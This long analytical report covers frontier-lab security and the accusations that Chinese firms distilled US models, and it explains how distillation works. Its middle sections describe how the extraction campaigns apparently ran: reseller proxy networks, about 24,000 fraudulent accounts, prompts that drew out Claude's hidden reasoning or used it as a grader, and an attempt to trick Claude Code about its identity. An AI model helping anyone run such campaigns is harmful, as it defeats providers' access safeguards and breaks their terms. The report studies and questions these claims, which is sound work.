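No government, court or company has publicly established that China has stolen frontier model weights from a US lab. Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe states regularly steal them. His source is a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a US consultancy that argues for much tighter lab security. He also repeats the report's account of researchers at one lab who joke that their employer is the leading Chinese AI lab because China is probably spying on all of it. People inside labs may know things that the public does not, but neither the belief nor the joke comes with a date, a model or a named witness. Both are weak evidence of theft, though they do suggest that some staff have little faith in their employer's security.

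The absence of a confirmed case is also weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND notes that most operations by advanced attackers persist for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Those who discover a theft often have reasons to keep quiet. By going public, an intelligence agency might reveal how it found out, and a company might alarm customers and investors. OpenAI kept a much smaller break-in to itself for more than a year.

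The known leaks of model weights were discovered because somebody posted the files. A spy who stole weights would run the model in secret, so what we can infer from the lack of known thefts by spies depends on what the thief wanted. If a Chinese company sold access to a stolen American model under its own name, outsiders could compare its answers with the original's and would probably notice. An intelligence service that used the model only for its own hacking or analysis might never be detected.

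China's motives for stealing weights were also limited until recently, according to Lohn, who expects them to grow as the leading models become useful for cyberattacks and companies hold back the strongest ones. AI companies have collected thousands of unfixed software vulnerabilities, which a hacking agency would want for their own sake. Even if the labs had no thefts up to 2025, that would be weak evidence that they will have none in 2027.

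### Why a file is easier to guard than an idea

A lab's weights are stored in a few very large files. RAND estimates the size of a frontier model in terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and expects it to grow. This size makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or block. A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy out, while the same connection could send customers over 150,000 words of answers every second. An attacker could still steal the weights slowly, but the lab would have more time to notice.

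Most employees and all customers need only the model's answers, so a lab can put the file containing the weights behind an interface that returns only answers. Anthropic's chief information security officer said in 2023 that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file. The main difficulty is keeping every copy equally safe. RAND's list of weaknesses includes extra copies on less secure systems.

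Algorithmic secrets are spread across code on researchers' computers, internal documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Many engineers, researchers and support staff need to know them to do their jobs. The hacker who got into OpenAI's forum in 2023 learned about the company's technology without accessing its models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate 44 ways of obtaining such secrets. The experts rated methods that exploit people or careless procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. An employee may unintentionally reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach may start with a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely starts with a request for secrets. By the time a security officer objects,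 the target may be too attached to the spy to listen.

The standard defense is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organize their scale around it, with stricter divisions at each level from the second upward. Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who could give away a complete training method and the number of computers on which an intruder could find it.

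Compartments also slow research, because a team cannot build on a result it doesn't know about and may waste computing time rediscovering it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at the top two levels to conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights. Protecting a file mostly restricts access to certain machines, while protecting what people know restricts whom they can talk to, where they can travel and what they can write down. A lab can also reasonably set different targets for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its methods.

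### What labs have changed

Labs have been hiring more people to catch spies. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to figures Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000, Ma reports. Some of the increase reflects the labs' rapid growth, and the number of hires does not measure how good their security is.

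Both labs have also recruited former senior officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, and in August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA.

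OpenAI and Meta have made the most visible physical changes. A Financial Times report of November 24, summarized by Constantin, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" that wall off parts of OpenAI's offices, with separate meeting areas for private and public use. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets its staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk. It has recruited from US intelligence agencies for some of the jobs monitoring its employees.

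Most of these measures correspond to the third level on the two RAND scales, where labs limit access and look for insider threats. They would make a theft like Ding's harder and easier to detect. They do much less against a state agency with new zero-days, and the December assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic came after most of the hiring. Rosen thinks companies will need the government's help against such attackers, including classified threat assessments and specialists they cannot easily hire.

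## What are Chinese labs accused of copying from US models, and how good is the evidence?

The measures that protect a lab's weights and research notes do little to protect its models' answers, because the lab sells those to customers. US companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of collecting these answers in bulk and training their own models on them. With some exceptions, OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Anthropic also doesn't sell access in China, so a Chinese lab usually breaks the rules just by querying its Claude models.

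The accusations have become more detailed since January 2025, but the accusers have kept most of the underlying data to themselves.

### OpenAI against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled some of the best American ones and reportedly cost very little to train. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorization, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reports that both companies claimed DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called it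 "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to create R1.

Anyone using V3, the base model for R1, could see that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood treats this as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled, but a model can also pick up the name and style innocently from web pages, which by 2024 contained a lot of text copied from ChatGPT. DeepSeek gave much the same explanation in material accompanying its 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature*. Mahmood also estimates that DeepSeek's researchers first used only a few accounts to create a few thousand examples, which is hard to reconcile with his claim of substantial scale.

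OpenAI went further in a memo to the House committee on February 12, 2026. It said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions by using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. In a passage of the memo quoted by The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs for distillation "in programmatic ways". It also reported suspicious activity from several other major Chinese developers, some university labs and, occasionally, Russia. It said some of them were now using its models to filter training data and imitate human feedback.

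This is better evidence than a chatbot that gets its own name wrong, because it describes what particular people did. But OpenAI published no account records, so the public can't check the claim against them. Any provider investigating distillation can see who sends requests and how its model answers, but not what the customer does with the answers, so it needs further evidence to show that they were used to train a particular model.

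### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What linked them to the company |
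|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways to handle politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Request metadata, shared infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans |

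MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the target of most earlier accusations, for about one percent. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produced material much like the reasoning traces that US providers hide. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it served as a reward model, the part of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt. DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

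Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the three companies. It compared the internet addresses and other details attached to the requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms. It distinguished distillation from ordinary use by looking for repetition. A single prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but Anthropic saw tens of thousands of variations on such prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

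The MiniMax case is the most convincing because Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were concentrated on a few skills, which looks more like data collection than help with daily programming. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the launch, though a company that only wanted programming help might also switch to a better model.

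Still, outsiders have only Anthropic's totals, its descriptions and an approximation of one prompt, so they cannot tell how many of the 16 million exchanges showed the repetitive pattern. Developers also query rival models to compare them with their own, and many programmers use Claude to write code.

### Buying access through resellers

Anthropic says the three labs reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services are known in the Chinese gray market as "transfer stations", according to the advisory from three US security agencies discussed below. A reseller spreads its customers' requests across a large pool of accounts and replaces any account that the provider bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

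Resellers hide the real customer, and the network Anthropic described mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The provider therefore has to work out which requests belong together and then who paid for them. Anthropic's attributions are inferences, and their reliability depends on details it has not published.

### Kimi K3 and the fifteen days

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks, which drew the attention of US officials. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model and had built an internal platform for distilling US models on a large scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials made similar claims, and that Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI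 co-founder Greg Brockman, however, said it was too early to tell whether developers had distilled recent Chinese models from OpenAI's.

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out only on July 1, two weeks before K3. Moonshot would have had to do the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days, which he suggested would deserve a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers said the claim lacked evidence.

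Xia's objection is a good argument against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable, because pretraining a large model takes weeks or months. It is weaker against the narrower claim that Moonshot finished most of K3 beforehand and used Fable's answers in the last stage of post-training. If MiniMax really switched to a new model within a day, two weeks is enough time to collect a lot of data. US officials have not published anything that would settle whether Moonshot did this.

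### The advisory of September 8, 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI then put the US government's case in one document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

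The agencies listed targets company by company:

- Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' programming, customer service dialogue and image creation.
- MiniMax gathered reasoning and programming data for its M2 model. It also tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.
- StepFun drew on several Claude and GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026 for its Step 4 model.
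- Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026.
- Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for K3, and GPT-4o data for the earlier K2.

MiniMax also used Claude Code to develop its own software, according to the agencies. That would breach Anthropic's regional restrictions, but using Claude to write code is different from training a model on Claude's answers. Any estimate of distillation that counts all of a company's traffic will therefore be too high.

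The agencies' two broadest claims have the least support. One is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", which the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of tokens a company collected does not show how much of its progress came from them, and researchers dispute the size of that contribution. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, found "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were distilling US models but thought it unlikely that distillation was the sole or even the primary reason they kept up. Toner leads the Georgetown center where Lohn works and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

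The agencies' other claim is that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They state this in both the summary and the attribution section but give no reason in either. It is also a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distill American models, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

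### Dates that cannot be right

The advisory's section on DeepSeek contains an error. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

The list fits the original R1 even worse. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. By then, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" (if the agencies meant GPT-4o mini) were available. The other nine models, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out later.

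DeepSeek kept the same names for later versions, releasing an updated R1 around the middle of 2025 and then V3.1 and V3.2. If the agencies meant all of these, the list makes sense but the end date is several months too early, perhaps because an analyst merged observations from different periods. In that case, DeepSeek may well have used every model on the list, but according to the advisory, only a few OpenAI models are possible sources for the R1 that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

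The error does not clear DeepSeek, but it makes the rest of the advisory less persuasive, because readers must take most of it on trust and three agencies missed a mistake they could have caught in a few minutes by checking the dates.

A smaller problem with Moonshot's list is that it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025 for anyone to download. Moonshot would not have needed to evade access controls to use it.

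The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure does understate what V3 cost to develop, but DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Chinese researchers have described in their own publications how they distilled American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 investigation, which AsiaOne carried. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned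 that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on the leaders' breakthroughs.

In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a similar process for languages other than Chinese. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training examples, then improved and graded the examples and trained smaller versions of Qwen on them. Researchers at the food-delivery company Meituan and at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in February 2026 that they had used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems.

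An earlier Reuters review of papers compiled by the Jamestown Foundation found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army also use distillation widely, MyJoyOnline reports. In one of the review's examples, a cyberwarfare unit distilled GPT-3.5, by then an old model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

These papers make it hard to deny that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. They are weaker evidence for the specific accusations, because they disclose their methods openly, and a paper about a few thousand answers is poor evidence that the same company covertly collected millions. Of the six accused companies, only Alibaba appears in these published examples. The case against the other five depends mainly on private observations by US companies and agencies.

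### What the accusers stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Chinese models that are often free to use, so they have a commercial reason to present those models as copies. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and uses the findings to defend them in its February post. It argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It also argues that distillation strengthens the case for controls, because doing it at scale requires advanced chips.

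Part of this argument is sound, because a developer does need chips to train on the answers it collects. But the argument would be hard to prove wrong, because its supporters could credit export controls if Chinese labs fall behind and blame distillation if they catch up. Anthropic offered no estimate of how much of the Chinese labs' progress came from Claude.

The disclosures also exposed the companies' own failures. Anthropic admitted that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had got past its checks, and OpenAI admitted that a year of enforcement had not stopped the practice. Anthropic gave the smallest number for DeepSeek, the most famous target, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to inflate the figures for political effect. Google also reported an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). The three companies'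 reports support one another, though all three have similar commercial interests.

The accusations are also useful to the US government. Officials were threatening sanctions in July, and the advisory came out a few weeks before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI governance.

Other labs, cloud providers and the authorities could check Anthropic's claims, since it said it was sharing technical indicators with them. None of them is neutral, so a court would be a better test. In Ding's trial, for example, the theft charges held up but the claim that he meant to help the Chinese government did not. As of the day after its post, Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

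### How China has answered

Chinese officials have mostly denied the accusations in general terms. The embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander" in April 2026. After the advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's AI came from technological self-reliance, but she did not address any of the allegations about individual companies (Stan 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). As of September 10, none of the six companies was known to have rebutted the allegations in detail either.

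In its July reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. A developer that distills only its own models might truthfully say both, but the ministry's flat denial is hard to reconcile with Chinese researchers' own papers.

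Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting the outputs of American models could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

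A 2026 commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*, argues that the US government blurs the line between learning from a model's outputs and stealing the model, and that American companies want help protecting investments threatened by cheaper rivals. It credits Chinese progress to domestic innovations such as DeepSeek's more efficient ways of handling long texts. These innovations are real, and DeepSeek published them, but a company that invents a better architecture can also train on a competitor's answers.

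### The charge of double standards

The Fudan commentary also accuses American developers of doing what they condemn in others. It points to Alpaca and Vicuna, early chatbots from Stanford and Berkeley trained on ChatGPT-style outputs or conversations. It also cites Composer 2, a model from the American coding tool Cursor. Cursor's makers did not admit that they had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until developers found that model's name in its responses.

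Alpaca and Vicuna, and Cursor's use of K2.5, are not very close comparisons to what Chinese labs are accused of. Toner notes that companies generally accept distillation by academics who are not building a commercial competitor, which covers Alpaca and Vicuna. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, so the complaint about Cursor is mostly that it didn't credit Moonshot.

Anthropic's complaint about copying is awkward because it has been accused of taking training data itself. Authors sued it for allegedly downloading about seven million pirated books. In June 2025 a California court held that training on lawfully acquired books could count as fair use but let the claims about the pirated copies proceed. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. After Anthropic accused the three Chinese labs, Elon Musk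 mocked it for complaining about the theft of material it had itself taken from human programmers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also called the complaint ironic, given how much internet data Anthropic had used without asking.

The authors' claims rested on copyright, while Anthropic's complaint against the Chinese labs is mainly that they broke its terms of service and used false accounts. But in both cases, a developer took other people's work without permission to build a competing product, and US labs have defended their own data collection as fair use. This weakens their moral claim to protection, but it has no bearing on whether MiniMax sent Claude 13 million requests.

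## How does distillation work, and how much capability does it transfer?

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between three Chinese labs and its Claude models, but the count doesn't measure how much the labs' own models learned. That depends on how a developer can use another model's text and how much work remains afterwards.

### The original method

Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a small network, the student, to imitate a large, accurate one, the teacher, so that serving many users would take less computation.

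A teacher network that sorts images gives every category a probability, including the wrong ones. It gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. A student model trained only on the correct label doesn't get this information. A student trained on all the teacher's probabilities also learns which things the teacher treats as similar, so it handles new cases more like the teacher does.

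Language models do the same with words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a token's score and *q* its probability. *T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more.

To distill, a developer runs both models on the same text and measures how far apart their probabilities are:

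$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The teacher's probabilities are *p*, the student's are *q*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This number, the loss, is smallest when the two match exactly. Both models use the same raised temperature during training, and the student returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards. When Hinton and his colleagues knew the right answer, they added a second term that rewards the student for giving it:

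$$L = \alpha T^2 L_{\text{soft}} + (1-\alpha)\left(-\log q_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and the best results came when the second term counted for much less than the first. The factor *T*² compensates for the soft term's gradients, which shrink as the temperature rises.

### An example with three words

Suppose a vocabulary has only three words, and the text so far is "She poured the milk into the". The temperature is 1.

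| | cup | bowl | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Student's probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Push on the student's scores if it sees all the teacher's probabilities | +0.20 | +0.03 | −0.23 |
| Push if it sees only the word "cup" | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With natural logarithms, the student's soft loss is 0.90. The lowest it could reach is 0.68, because the teacher spreads its probability over three words. Training changes each word's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's. With all three probabilities, the student learns that "bowl" is a reasonable word and "car" is not. Training on only the chosen word would push "bowl" and "car" down equally, although the teacher gives "bowl" 14 times the probability of "car". Raising the temperature to 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09, which gives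 the unlikely words more weight in the loss.

A copier could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times. In a hundred samples, "cup" would appear about 70 times and "bowl" about 28, and the average push would be close to that from the full probabilities. This works for one word, but answers run to thousands of words, each of which depends on those before it, so samples soon diverge and the copier usually sees only one word at each point in an answer.

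The original method works very well when the developer owns the teacher. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when they trained it to match the large one, which closed 91 percent of the gap. They also removed every 3 from the student's training examples, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. After they adjusted a single setting, the student still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

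### What a paid interface leaves out

At every step, a model like Claude or GPT computes a probability for each of perhaps 100,000 or more tokens, but customers receive only the token it picked. Some interfaces have also listed the few likeliest tokens. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that the technical form of distillation, which requires the full distribution, is therefore impossible through such an interface. He thinks "synthetic data" would describe today's practice better.

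What copiers can do is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the question and *y* is the teacher's answer, split into tokens. The loss is higher when the student gives a lower probability to the token the teacher wrote next. In the three-word example, the loss is 0.69, the negative logarithm of the 0.50 probability that the student gave "cup". Pretraining uses essentially the same formula on web pages.

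Text is easier to work with in some ways, because the two models don't need the same vocabulary and the developer can discard bad answers before training. But Lambert says that in many cases a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, so a copier needs skilled researchers to find out which data help.

Open-weight models don't have this limit. Anyone who downloads one can read all its probabilities and use either the original method or a newer one called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. According to Lambert, post-training increasingly depends on versions of on-policy distillation with several teachers. A Chinese lab can use this method with its own models or a rival's open-weight ones, but not with Claude.

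### Why copiers want the reasoning

If a student model is trained on only the final answers to hard problems, it mostly learns to guess. If the training data also includes the reasoning behind each answer, often several thousand tokens long, the model learns to break problems down, check results and go back after mistakes. US providers mostly hide these reasoning traces, so copiers look for ways to get them anyway.

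According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning after the fact, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A reconstruction probably leaves out most of the false starts, but it still gives a plausible route from question to answer. Lambert suspects that Google quickly stopped showing customers Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

*How distillation is used today*, a post from August 2026, describes distillation as a key step in supervised fine-tuning and in midtraining, a stage before post-training in which developers train the model on more selected material. It argues that the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens. The post also uses distillation to explain why some Chinese models say they are Claude. A model that learns to predict the next token picks up clusters of words that often appear together,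 and these can include the teacher's name.

### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

In its simplest form, the training signal in reinforcement learning is:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log q(y)\,\right]$$

The symbol *r*(*y*) is the score of an attempt *y*, and the small *y* ~ *q* means that the attempts come from the student itself. They have to, because the method works by separating the student's good habits from its bad ones. A student that tends to drop minus signs improves when its attempts with dropped signs score badly, and a teacher that never drops one can't provide those attempts. In principle, a developer could use the teacher's attempts by weighting each one by the ratio of the student's probability of producing it to the teacher's. But a paid interface hides the teacher's probability, and the ratio is usually close to zero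 for texts of thousands of tokens.

Lambert says that generating attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, so a lab that distills still needs its own chips for this stage. He considers this the biggest factor that Anthropic's accusations left out.

A teacher model can still help with reinforcement learning by writing the problems. Anthropic says copiers sometimes want tens of thousands of unique tasks from Claude for this purpose. Lambert says good prompts are now often the hardest part of a dataset to get, especially prompts paired with a carefully designed environment where a model can act and be scored. A copier might therefore gain more from new tasks than from another million answers.

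The teacher model can also grade answers. A program can check mathematics and code, but a person or model has to judge essays and advice, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as the live grader in a large training run, because it had spread its requests over so many accounts. He finds it more plausible that DeepSeek was running a small experiment or collecting data to start training its own grader.

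Using a top model as a live grader would also be expensive. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If Fable read ten million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the reading alone would cost $10 million. A large Chinese company could pay that, but it would have to send a trillion tokens through accounts that Anthropic was trying to close.

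### How much text the copiers collected

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and compared the total with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each | Multiple of Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 |
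| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion | 0.08 to 0.19 |

MiniMax and Moonshot together account for 164 to 410 billion tokens. Lambert rounds this to 150 to 400 billion and thinks it is enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's share is at most a fifth the size of one open model's fine-tuning set, and he expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

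These figures depend heavily on his assumption about the length of each exchange. The NSA, CISA and FBI described "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for six Chinese companies and several American providers. Taken literally, that is closer to thousands of tokens per exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, all 16 million exchanges would contain fewer tokens than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. The agencies may have used "billions" loosely, but a tenfold or greater difference in either direction changes the conclusion.

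The usable amount is also smaller than the total. A programming agent usually resends the whole conversation at each turn, so a count that includes the input counts the same text many times. On the other hand, Anthropic could count only what it detected, and the Chinese labs also used other American models.

At Fable 5's price for written tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $7.5 million to $20 million. The models that the three companies queried had different prices, and the agencies say Chinese companies cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Even so, the data cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to build a leading system. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. A company with money but too few chips can pay an American lab to do some of the computing, and he thinks accessing a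 banned interface is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

### How close students come to their teachers

In one of the first large experiments with copying chatbots, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT-style data (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its confident style. On tests of knowledge and problem solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well.

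Less than two weeks later, Microsoft researchers got a much better result by collecting explanations as well as answers. Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Orca* (2023), trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about five million ChatGPT answers and one million from GPT-4, many with step-by-step explanations. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 49.7 percent, about the same as ChatGPT (48.9) but far below GPT-4 (67.4). Vicuna, an imitation model of the same size, scored 23.3.

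Reasoning models made small datasets much more effective for distillation. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, rose from 8 to 15 without the paper's additional technique for making the model reason longer. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the Qwen model had presumably learned the mathematics already and learned from the traces to work through a problem at length.

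The most useful comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning is in DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, because DeepSeek tried both methods on the same model. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and that copy scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. It fine-tuned another copy on 800,000 examples that R1 had produced, and that copy scored 72.6 percent. R1, which is about 20 times as large, scored 79.8 percent. Distillation closed more than three quarters of the gap between the first copy and R1, and used much less computing power.

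The same paper contains the best evidence that a large model can learn to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its large base model using only reinforcement learning, with no example reasoning. R1-Zero scored 71.0 percent, about nine points behind R1, and its reasoning was harder to read and sometimes switched languages. The gap reflects all of R1's additional training, of which the starting examples were only one step. For a large model, then, the examples helped but were not essential. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the base model had been trained on web pages that contained text from ChatGPT.

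Most of these studies pair a small student model with a much larger teacher. Chinese labs also use distillation to train their largest models and then put those models through long reinforcement learning, so the R1-Zero comparison is closer to their situation than the impressive results with small models.

According to Lambert, the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and the developers of the leading fully open reasoning datasets have had great difficulty switching to the strongest available models as teachers. This weakens the idea that a Chinese lab needs the newest American model.

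### Central to Chinese progress, or oversold?

The US agencies called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI development. They said it gives the companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and reduces what they spend to train a frontier model, but did not say by how much. Anthropic said Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, which is easier to defend because a significant part need not be the largest.

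A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, as AsiaOne reported. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and had reasons to favor the positions they took, so their statements mainly show that people with inside knowledge disagree. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to Chinese teams short of computing power because an American model answers a difficult question once, at some expense, and they can use the answer repeatedly in training.

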